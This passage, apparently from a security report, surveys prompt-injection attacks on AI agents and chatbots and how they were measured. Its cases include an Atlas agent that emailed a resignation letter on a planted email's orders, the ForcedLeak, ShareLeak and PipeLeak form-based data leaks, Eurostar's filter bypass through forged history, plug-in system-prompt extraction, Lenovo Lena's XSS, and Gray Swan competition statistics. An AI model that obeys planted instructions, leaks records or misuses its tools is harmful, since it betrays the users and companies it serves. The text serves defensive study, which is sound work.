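Rehberger says this kind of protection is worth adopting, though when he wrote up his talk he doubted that Microsoft's Copilots had it yet. He adds that it mainly limits large leaks and that small amounts of data may still get through. The warning also works only if the user reads it, and OpenAI worries that frequent warnings train people to click through them.

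Six days after the ZombieAgent repair, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It compared the problem to online scams, which also persist despite better defences. The company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, partly by training a model to find new ones before outsiders do.

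One attack that model found shows that controlling web addresses is not enough, because an agent can also do damage through actions it takes in the user's name. OpenAI planted an email in a test user's inbox, and the user then asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI responded by training the agent against the new attacks and strengthening the safeguards around it. It also advises users to give agents narrow tasks and to read each confirmation request before approving it.

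## Business agents that took orders from public web forms

Most of the Copilot leaks could begin only when an employee asked a question or clicked a link. Companies also run agents that process customers' enquiries in the background, sometimes unsupervised. Between September 2025 and April 2026, two security companies published three attacks, called ForcedLeak, ShareLeak and PipeLeak, that made such agents hand over business records. All three were researchers' demonstrations, and each began with a stranger filling in a form. In October 2026, thieves used one of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's own AI tools, though not a form, to take about $6.3 billion from the company.

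### From a web form to an outgoing email

Suppose a furniture company's website has a contact form. A visitor enters a name, an email address and a message, and the website saves them in the customer database. Either the new entry automatically starts an AI agent, or a salesperson later asks the agent to handle it. The agent reads the message, checks whether the visitor has bought anything before, and writes and sends a reply.

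The work is repetitive and customers like quick answers, so automating it is an obvious step. But the agent then has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private records, text from strangers and a way to send messages out. Requiring a login would defeat the purpose of the form, which is to hear from people the company doesn't know yet. Other channels can be just as open to strangers. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* lists web chat, email inboxes and forms among the inputs to agents built with Copilot Studio, and notes that web chat does not require a login by default.

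Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* explains that when staff ask about an enquiry, the model retrieves the stored message and can follow instructions hidden in it as if they were part of its prompt.

Forms make this problem harder because they are supposed to contain requests. A visitor who writes "please email me your price list" is giving the agent an instruction that the company wants it to follow, so a filter that blocked all requests would make the form useless.

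An employee chatting with an assistant might notice a strange answer. When a form starts the agent directly, the only person who reads the answer may be the one who receives the email. BeyondMachines, a security news site, points out that the planted text may also sit in the database until an employee's routine request triggers it, and by then the form entry may be weeks old.

### ShareLeak: an email tool in the wrong hands

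Capsule Security reported a vulnerability called ShareLeak to Microsoft on November 24, 2025. It affected agents that companies had built in Copilot Studio to process forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and lists. Capsule entered text that looked as if it came from the operator. The agent then ignored its real instructions and, according to Adversa AI, sent data out through its connected email tool.

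The earlier leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly relied on hiding data in web addresses. ShareLeak was simpler because the operator had given the agent a legitimate way to send messages to outsiders. Safeguards that look for suspicious links or images would find little to flag in an ordinary email from the company's own account.

Microsoft released a patch on January 15, 2026, 52 days after the report. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that customers did not have to do anything. PointGuard AI's *Copilot Studio Leak* dates the public catalogue entry, CVE-2026-21520, to January 22. Capsule published its findings in April.

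The flaw scored 7.5 on the CVSS scale, and Microsoft separately rated it critical. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reproduces the flaw's entry, which shows that an attacker needed no login and no action by any user. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality, but it was kept lower because there was no damage to data or to the service. The entry lists no known exploitation.

### Did data leave after Microsoft's patch?

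Accounts of ShareLeak disagree about whether the patch worked. Claw Times, a news site, reported that Microsoft's patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration" and called this the critical finding. Adversa AI instead says that safety controls detected the leak in the demonstrated attack but did not block it. If Adversa AI is right, the demonstration shows a weakness in the original safeguards and is not evidence that the patch failed.

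Adversa AI's version is more likely, because "a safeguard flagged the request and the data left anyway" could easily have been garbled into "Microsoft patched the flaw and the data left anyway". Claw Times also calls the patch four months old, when it was three months old at publication. The error is small, but it is relevant because the dispute is about the order of events.

It remains unclear, however, whether the fix worked. Adversa AI is a security vendor summarising someone else's research, and it does not say when the detection failed. The catalogue entry confirms that Microsoft released an official fix, but not that the fix withstood new attempts. Only a successful test attack on a patched agent would prove that it failed.

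A narrow repair would not be surprising, because an earlier fix on Microsoft's platform appeared to be narrow. In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers reported that they had built an agent in Copilot Studio and got it to leak data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the problem within two months, but the researchers' later tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognised their particular attack text. They did not think it made other agents safe.

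In either version, the detection did not help the victim. A classifier that flags a message has to stop the agent, or at least hold the email until someone reviews it. If it only logs a warning, the company learns about the theft afterwards.

### ForcedLeak and PipeLeak: the same form, a different exit

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies run agents on those records. A feature called Web-to-Lead turns entries in a public form into "leads", or possible customers. In September 2025, Noma Security published a vulnerability called ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

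Noma planted instructions in the form's description field, which had room for 42,000 characters, far more than a normal enquiry needs. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent then followed them and sent customer data to an outside web address.

Salesforce's list of permitted sites should have stopped ForcedLeak, but it still included a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled. The domain's registration had expired, so an attacker could have bought it and received the data there. The Copilot leaks instead exploited permitted sites that forwarded requests elsewhere.

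*ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, lists three causes: too little checking of context, a model that followed injected instructions too readily, and the gap in the permitted-site rules. Salesforce's fix mainly addressed the third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company re-secured the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses. BeyondMachines dates the enforcement to September 8, 2025, 42 days after Noma's report.

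The list of trusted web addresses was a reasonable repair because it did not depend on the model recognising an attack, but it could not stop an agent from using its email tool. In April 2026 Capsule published PipeLeak, an attack that also began with text in a lead form and an employee asking the agent to process the lead. This time the agent could email lead records out in bulk.

| Flaw | Platform | What set it off | How data left | Main response |
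|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Agentforce | An employee's question about a lead | Web request to an expired domain | Trusted web addresses enforced |
| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | The form entry itself | Email | Patch and a CVE |
| PipeLeak | Agentforce | An employee's request to process a lead | Email | Human confirmation by default for email |

ForcedLeak had a severity score of 9.4 and ShareLeak 7.5, even though ShareLeak did not need an employee to do anything. The difference is probably due in part to who scored the flaws and how, so the scores are a poor guide to which was worse.

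Neither repair would remove text that strangers had already planted, so BeyondMachines advised Agentforce customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries. This would be tedious for most companies, but a planted message that fails against today's safeguards might work after a company adds a new tool to its agent.

### A catalogue number and a new default

Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE even though it made the repair itself. Salesforce had issued neither a CVE nor a public advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published. A CVE is useful even when a company hosts its own software. The company can argue that customers do not need a CVE for something they cannot install, but customers who see one learn that their data may have been exposed and have a reason to check their records.

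The summary in the ShareLeak entry describes an attacker viewing sensitive information over a network but doesn't mention forms, emails or planted instructions. A customer who read it in January would have learned that the flaw was serious but would have had little idea what to look for until April.

Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times, which credits the news site VentureBeat. That claim covers only one scenario, and similar attacks may still work. The company also switched on human confirmation by default for emails that agents send. This measure is broader because it applies to any email an agent proposes, regardless of which form the instruction came from or how persuasive it was.

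The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes vulnerabilities that researchers discovered and records patches from both companies, although its title suggests that criminals stole data.

### What human confirmation costs

In the PipeLeak case, human confirmation would be only a minor nuisance, because the employee has just asked the agent to process a lead and is probably still at the screen to make one more click. If the program shows the recipient and the full text, the employee should easily spot a long list of other customers' details.

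Approving each reply is a much greater burden when the agent starts by itself whenever a form arrives. Suppose the furniture company gets 300 enquiries a day and checking each emailed reply carefully takes 20 seconds. Someone then spends 100 minutes a day on approvals, and an enquiry sent at midnight waits until morning. The company still saves the time it takes to write the replies, but it loses the instant, unattended service it probably bought the agent for.

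The reviewer may also stop paying attention. If one enquiry in 10,000 is hostile, the reviewer will approve more than a month of harmless emails before seeing a bad one. By then, many people would be approving emails without reading them. OpenAI worries that the same could happen with warnings in ChatGPT.

An operator can reduce these drawbacks by requiring confirmation only for unusual emails, such as those with attachments or records from more than one customer. The operator should use ordinary code, not the model, to identify these emails.

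Letting the agent reply only to the address in the form would not be enough, because a thief could enter their own. Meta's account recovery tool had a similar fault when it sent reset links to addresses that attackers supplied.

A better permission check would limit what the agent can read. To handle one enquiry, the agent usually needs only the visitor's own record from the customer database and some public product information. If the code enforces this limit, a manipulated agent can leak very little, and the company can let most replies go out without human review. But anyone can type an existing customer's name into a form, so the agent should not disclose that customer's record until the visitor has proved who they are.

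Human confirmation is therefore a sensible default for a platform such as Agentforce, because the vendor can't know what each customer's agent needs to read. For an operator who does know, restricting the agent's access is a better choice. Operators under pressure to answer quickly may also turn confirmation off.

### Binance: a real theft, and an AI tool along the way

The Binance theft began on October 29, 2026. Within hours, the company's first notice, *Security Incident Update*, put the total impact at around $6.3 billion and pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), Binance published a longer report on November 3 that listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, but North Korea rejects the accusation.

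The preparation took months and relied mostly on familiar tricks. In June an engineer on the team that handles Binance's wallets, which hold and move cryptocurrency, clicked on an advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a job "assignment" that contained malware.

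On October 20, the attackers reached the AI tool through the second engineer's computer and used it to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on wallets. One of those machines held credentials for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used these credentials to run a malicious script, and the transfers began. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the transfers continued for nearly four hours and that Binance's response led to about $2.85 billion being frozen.

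Some headlines and introductions overstate AI's role in these events. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the internal tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but later writes that they used it to reach two developers' systems and carried out the theft with stolen credentials. The tool helped the hackers move from one employee's computer to others, but no account describes it approving a payment.

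Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames a different AI tool. "Vibe coding" means having AI write one's software, and the engineer in June had wanted to install a popular coding assistant. But the malware was in a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing other software, so a malicious advertisement could also have caught a developer with no interest in AI.

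The accounts by Muncaster and AsiaOne do not identify the internal tool or explain how it gave the attackers control of other computers. Landymore calls it "hijacked", Binance's report "compromised", and others write only that the attackers used it. These words could describe quite different failures:

- The attackers may have planted instructions that the tool's model followed. This would be a prompt injection.
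- They may have used the tool normally through the engineer's account. The model could then have worked exactly as intended, and the fault would lie in permissions that let one engineer's account affect colleagues' machines.
- They may have altered the tool's software or stolen its credentials, as they might with any internal program.

Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This fits the second possibility best, but it is weak evidence because a company would probably do the same after any serious intrusion. The attackers also may not have needed the tool, since they already controlled one engineer's computer and might have found another way to the rest.

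Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other steps, from the fake recruiter to an overly broad deployment permission, and said that "none of it required a model". He called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, but his reading fits the published sequence of events.

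The theft also shows why a safeguard has to cover every way to perform an action. The attackers submitted transactions through the service that signs them, outside the normal withdrawal process, so suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them, and that independent experts will review its findings. The review may establish whether anyone tricked the AI tool or it simply had too much access.

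## Eurostar's website assistant and the flaws of chatbot plug-ins

Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and mainland Europe, had a website chatbot that answered general questions but couldn't access bookings or customer accounts. A filter checked visitors' messages before they reached the model. In 2025 a security tester got around the filter through a fault in the ordinary software that passed the conversation to the model, so he or she didn't need to write a message that could fool the filter. Researchers in California found a cruder version of the same fault in ready-made chatbot software used by about 8,000 websites.

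### A filter that checked only the newest message

Ross Donald works for Pen Test Partners, a British firm that tests computer security. Eurostar had not hired the firm but had a published policy inviting outsiders to report flaws. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the discovery began when a researcher was planning a train trip from London.

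On Eurostar's site, the visitor's browser stored the conversation and sent it back with every new message. Willing (2025) explains in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that messages could carry a cryptographic signature, a code showing that the text had passed the filter. The code normally stops matching if anyone changes the text, so the design is sound as long as the company's server checks the signature on every message the browser sends back.

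Eurostar's server checked only the newest message. Visitors control what their browsers send, so they could alter earlier messages, which the server passed to the model unchecked. A better filter would not have helped, because the altered text never reached it. The server can fix this without a better model by checking the signature on every message, or by storing the conversation itself and accepting only the new message from the browser.

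### What the tester obtained

Once past the filter, Donald used prompt injection to obtain the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also got the chatbot to include web-page code in its replies, and the chat window treated the code as part of the page instead of showing it as text. Finally, he found that the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

Donald did not obtain other customers' data, and his firm said it had not tried to. Hackaday's *Great Trains, Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) notes that he could direct the chatbot's output only to himself. He thought the unchecked identifiers might let an attacker insert code into someone else's chat, but he did not test this. A Eurostar spokesperson said in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that "no sensitive customer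 data was at risk".

A developer of the testing tool Promptfoo argues on the personal site mldangelo that most of these findings were not vulnerabilities. In the developer's view, a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm, such as access to another person's data, and steering a public help chatbot with unapproved text achieves little if the chatbot can only talk. The developer accepts that displaying unchecked code was a real security bug, but considers it minor because Donald had shown only that visitors could attack themselves.

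This is a fair description of the harm in 2025, and it fits Microsoft's own test for a vulnerability. Donald himself wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious". He was mainly concerned about what would happen if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to personal data or account details. That concern is reasonable, because a company adding a booking tool might not re-examine the chat software underneath it, and a harmless fault could then become serious.

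### Lost reports and an accusation of blackmail

Pen Test Partners emailed its findings to Eurostar's reporting address on June 11, 2025, and wrote again on June 18, but got no answer. On July 7 Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which summarises a story in The Register, reports that a reply about a week later directed Munro to the reporting programme, which the firm had already used. On July 31 the firm learned that Eurostar had no record of its report.

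After the first report, Eurostar had handed its disclosure programme to a contractor and opened a new page with a form. An older version of its *Responsible Disclosure* policy asked people to email reports and promised to deal with them promptly. A later version sends people to a separate website. The June report apparently got lost in the change, and Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost too.

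In its *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach people who can fix the problem. Eurostar had such an address, but it also needed someone to keep checking the inbox during the move.

In the LinkedIn exchange, a Eurostar security executive then suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the issue could be seen as blackmail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). This is somewhat milder than the outright accusation in some headlines. Donald objected that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none.

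A security manager has some reason to be wary of strangers who write about flaws, because extortionists do the same. Eurostar's policy reserves the right to respond to "extortion attempts". But Pen Test Partners had used the official address twice before trying LinkedIn, and Eurostar mentioned no threat in its remarks to City AM. A hostile reply can discourage other researchers from reporting flaws, especially those unsure of their legal protection.

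Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the original email. It told City AM that it encourages responsible disclosure and that "any issues identified during early testing were addressed promptly". But the company had no record of the report 50 days after receiving it, so "promptly" is hard to accept unless Eurostar was counting from the day it found the email.

Pen Test Partners published its account on December 22, 2025. Willing reports that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing "if they even fully fixed every issue". SiliconANGLE and Briefly report only that Eurostar fixed some of the flaws, which is the safer wording given Donald's doubt.

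### Plug-ins that trusted the whole conversation

Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website with a plug-in, ready-made software that passes visitors' messages to a commercial language model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plug-ins. Seven work with WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and ten work on any site.

The researchers searched an August 2024 archive of the public web for traces of the plug-ins and found them on 10,417 websites, including those of local governments, universities and airports. They checked 200 of these sites at random, and 125 had a chatbot that answered questions. The number of sites with traces of the plug-ins had risen to 17,474 by April 2025.

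The team installed each plug-in on a test site and inspected what the browser sent. Eight of the 17 sent some or all of the conversation history from the browser and did not verify it. The study names them only as P1, P2, P4, P7, P11, P12, P16 and P17. They ran on about 8,000 of the sites, and two suppliers' plug-ins, P1 and P2, accounted for roughly 6,400 of those.

The researchers left out larger commercial services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to these faults, so these figures don't describe company chatbots in general. Eurostar's case suggests that larger companies can make a related mistake, but a single case can't show how often they do.

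Seven of the eight plug-ins also accepted forged messages labelled as system instructions, and P7 accepted ones labelled as the chatbot's own replies. The reports on Eurostar do not describe this problem. A model trained to rank instructions by source depends on the surrounding program to label them correctly, so if a visitor can choose the label, the model can put the visitor's instructions first even when it follows its training.

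### System prompts from 219 of 300 websites

Kaya and colleagues tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen websites that used P1. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 219 sites, or 73%. It is fairer to compare the 1% with the 56% than with the 73%, which combines two methods.

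The researchers could not see the real prompts, so they counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. A model can invent such text, but most of the leaks were probably genuine. Of the prompts they collected, 76% closely followed known templates and 31% were exact copies, which the models are unlikely to have produced by chance.

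The prompts were also mostly harmless. Operators had typically added a name for the chatbot, a business address or a preferred tone to a standard template. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their own chatbots, as mldangelo points out. Kaya and colleagues argue that a leaked prompt still helps an attacker plan the next attempt. It probably does, but rules that work only while they are secret are a more basic problem. Operators should assume that customers can read the system prompt, and should leave out passwords, private data and the largest discount they would offer.

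Some plug-ins leaked information without any trick. P7, P8, P16 and P17 exposed the operator's system prompt in plain text. P12, which ran on more than 130 sites, exposed the operator's OpenAI access key to visitors' browsers. That leak was more serious because anyone who copied the key could use OpenAI's service at the operator's expense.

### Stricter instructions did not protect the tools

Kaya and colleagues also measured what forged messages could make a chatbot do. They simulated a water-bottle seller's chatbot with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, they tried to make it write computer code, which a sales assistant has no reason to do. In another, they tried to make it misuse a notification tool to post a link in a company-wide Slack channel.

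They repeated both tests with a basic system prompt, a stricter one that ruled out unrelated tasks, and the stricter prompt with an explicit ban on coding. Each percentage below is the share of 110 runs in which the forbidden result occurred, averaged over all 11 models.

| System prompt | Code, visitor's message | Code, forged chatbot reply | Tool misuse, visitor's message | Tool misuse, forged chatbot reply |
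|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 59% | 37% | 48% |
| Stricter | 0% | 38% | 38% | 67% |
| Stricter, coding banned | 0% | 15% | 37% | 71% |

Stricter instructions stopped visitors from getting code through ordinary messages and made forged messages less successful, but they did nothing to prevent misuse of the tool. The rules about the chatbot's role evidently did not carry over to how it used the tool. The researchers recommend writing separate, stricter instructions for each tool, which reduced attack success rates by 40% to 75% when they tried it.

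One of the new instructions to the chatbot was to use only the Slack channel the operator had chosen. Ordinary code could enforce that rule completely by restricting the chatbot to that channel.

The averages combine very different results from different models. With ordinary visitor messages, Google's three models misused the tool in all 90 runs and OpenAI's five in 2 of 150. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The difference between ordinary and forged messages is more likely to persist, because it reflects a flaw in the plug-in as well as the models' weakness.

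Tools also spread quickly. P1's supplier introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 P1 chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 used tools made by the site's own developers. Data exposed by the plug-in suggested that some of these tools could look up orders, query databases or help recover passwords. The researchers did not test them on live sites because that might have changed real records.

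### Customer reviews as a way in

Fifteen of the plug-ins could also collect text from the operator's website to help the chatbot answer questions. They did not separate the shop's own product descriptions from comments by strangers, which creates a risk of indirect prompt injection through malicious reviews.

Kaya and colleagues examined 100 online shops that used P1 and found 13 whose chatbots repeated specific details from customer reviews. They planted nothing on these sites, so the 13% is the share of shops that were exposed, not the share successfully attacked. Seven plug-ins increased the risk by giving the collected text the same label as the operator's instructions. Labelling it as tool output, which has the lowest rank, was the best defence in the simulated shop. Even with that label and a stricter system prompt, about 5% to 10% of attempts succeeded.

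### Which suppliers repaired the flaw

The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to all eight suppliers in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, P1's supplier had moved message handling to its own server, which removed the flaw without any need to detect forgeries. P1 ran on about half of the affected sites, so this repair protected more of them than all the other responses combined.

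P2's supplier acknowledged the problem but did not fix it, because "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". Instead, the plug-in now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. The supplier's concern about breaking customers' websites is understandable, but the warning protects only owners who read the log and know how to respond. The remaining suppliers had either not replied or not fixed the flaw when the study appeared in November 2025, more than a year after the reports.

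Site owners could not easily have found the forged-history flaw because none of the eight plug-ins' control panels originally showed any sign of forged messages. Outside researchers also missed it, even though P2 and P7 each had more than ten CVEs for familiar web faults. It went unnoticed for nearly two years, perhaps because people checking the plug-ins were looking for the kinds of fault they already knew.

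### Lenovo's Lena and the employee who opens the chat

Donald could run code only in his own browser, but a similar display flaw in Lena, the customer service chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo, could harm other people. Researchers at the news site Cybernews reported the flaw in August 2025. They had used a single message of about 400 characters to make Lena, which ran on ChatGPT, produce an answer containing web-page code.

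Cyber Security News' *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Let Attackers Run Remote Scripts on Corporate Machines* reports that the code ran when support staff viewed the conversation. It could then steal their session cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise logged-in users. Fisher (2025) explains that an attacker with a stolen cookie could have entered Lenovo's support system without a password, read live chats and perhaps searched past ones.

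The developer at mldangelo had named this as one way Eurostar's display flaw could have become serious, if the company showed chat transcripts to its support agents. The severity of such a flaw therefore depends on who opens the chat.

OODA Loop's *Critical flaw plagues Lenovo AI chatbot* traces the problem to weak checks on the chatbot's input and output. Lena was tricked into writing the code, but a model can write code for many harmless reasons, so the support system should have displayed it as plain text. This conversion also has to happen early enough, and Microsoft's Copilot search page did it too late.

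Cybernews also warned that the flaw could give attackers a route into the rest of Lenovo's network, in a report that appears in the AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025). This is less certain than the exposure of the cookies because it predicts what a thief might do next. Cybernews told Lenovo about the flaw before publishing, and Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) reports that the company had since taken steps to protect its systems. BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions* describes the flaw as fixed.

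A year later, the security firm Positive Security found a display flaw in its own bank's chatbot, which could read customer data and trigger actions. The firm's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant code in a document a customer uploaded or in the reference line of a bank transfer. A customer who then asked for a list of the month's transactions could have lost control of the banking session. The bank quickly fixed the flaw after the firm reported it. Donald had feared a similar danger for Eurostar, whose chatbot was not connected to accounts.

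Many chatbots that otherwise only answer questions can email a customer a copy of the conversation, a tool their operators may have overlooked. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti found that some of these features did not properly check who was asking. He could make them send fraudulent messages to other people from the company's trusted address. De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties.

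## How often restrictions fail under test

Case reports show that restrictions fail, but rarely how often, because companies seldom publish the number of unsuccessful attempts. Meta gave no such number for the Instagram takeovers, and neither did the companies behind the AI shopkeepers. Competitions can show how often restrictions fail, because their organisers choose the targets, record every attempt and decide beforehand what counts as a success.

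### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants tried about 1.8 million times to make agents based on 22 different models break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

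The organisers built 44 simulated deployments, each with an agent, a set of rules, simulated tools and a specific forbidden result. One agent handled medical records and had to keep other patients' files private. Another, a shopping assistant, had information showing that its user was 14, and participants tried to make it buy a gun. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and did not know which model they were attacking. Automated systems judged each submission first, and experts from the British and US government institutes could review appeals.

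Participants repeatedly got every model to break its restrictions, and they succeeded at least once in each of the 44 deployments. The table gives the share of user sessions in which participants obtained the forbidden result.

| Forbidden result | Both routes | Indirect injection | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 12.7% | 27.1% | 5.7% |
| Leaking confidential data | 17.1% | 29.8% | 7.8% |
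| Taking a prohibited action | 15.9% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
| Producing prohibited content | 8.9% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Adopting a harmful goal | 7.0% | No figure | 7.0% |

Planted instructions worked almost five times as often as messages from the user, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. An agent that resists a persistent user may therefore still follow instructions planted in a document. Perhaps developers had spent longer training models to resist hostile users than to resist planted instructions. But participants chose their own targets, so the two kinds of attack may also have differed in difficulty.

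More capable models were not reliably harder to trick. Gray Swan found only a weak link between a model's resistance to attacks and its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed widely in how well they resisted attacks. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to trick. Giving models more time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

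### The same successes, two different rates

The overall rate in the table is 12.7% because Gray Swan divided successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%.

If a participant sends four messages in one conversation and only the last one works, the success rate is 25% per attempt but 100% per session. If both of the competition's rates count the same successes, there were roughly 490,000 sessions, averaging between three and four attempts each.

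Both rates are correct, but an operator who wants to know how many hostile messages will get through needs the rate per attempt. The rate per session is closer to the chance that one determined visitor succeeds before leaving.

Gray Swan also produced much higher figures by selecting 4,700 successful attacks and running them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single try made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of deployments, depending on the model, and ten tries did so in nearly all deployments for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on some model, the rates don't show how often an ordinary attacker starting from scratch would succeed.

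### A second contest, with hidden attacks

Gray Swan's next large contest, held in late 2025, tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. In the contest, 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen.

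In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of its summary.

Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The earlier competition's rate was 3.4%, but the similarity means little because this one used newer models and a different task. Participants could see an agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Among submitted attempts, the success rate was 12.8%.

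Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final results, participants beat even Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

More capable models again did only slightly better. The correlation between ability and attack success was -0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. The pattern was clearer within the Claude family, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from the most to the least capable model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored nearly the same on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than ability.

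Participants in the contest could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas an outsider attacking a real system would usually have to guess. The study therefore treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This is reasonable for attackers about as skilled as the participants, but better attackers could succeed more often. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off.

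These contests mainly measure the model's behaviour. An attack counted as a success if the agent requested a forbidden payment from a simulated tool, even though a permission check in a real shop might have refused the payment.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects any other. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

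1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The 2025 success rate for direct injection was 5.7% per session, which gives an attacker a 44% chance of at least one success in ten sessions. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5% per attempt, which gives an attacker an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts and a 99% chance after a thousand. Few customers would type a thousand messages to get a discount, but a program could send them cheaply.

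The formula is an approximation, because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and operated a computer through its screen. The formula predicts a success rate of about 96% after 16 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The actual rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

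*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, shows a larger discrepancy. On the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, attackers succeeded 0.6% of the time with one try and 4.8% with 100 tries, where the formula would predict 45%. The summary elsewhere gives a one-try rate of 0.1%, from which the formula would predict about 10% for 100 tries, still twice the observed rate.

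The main reason is probably that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts help only on tasks where a single attempt has some chance of success. If attacks always succeed on one task out of ten and never on the other nine, the average success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after a thousand.

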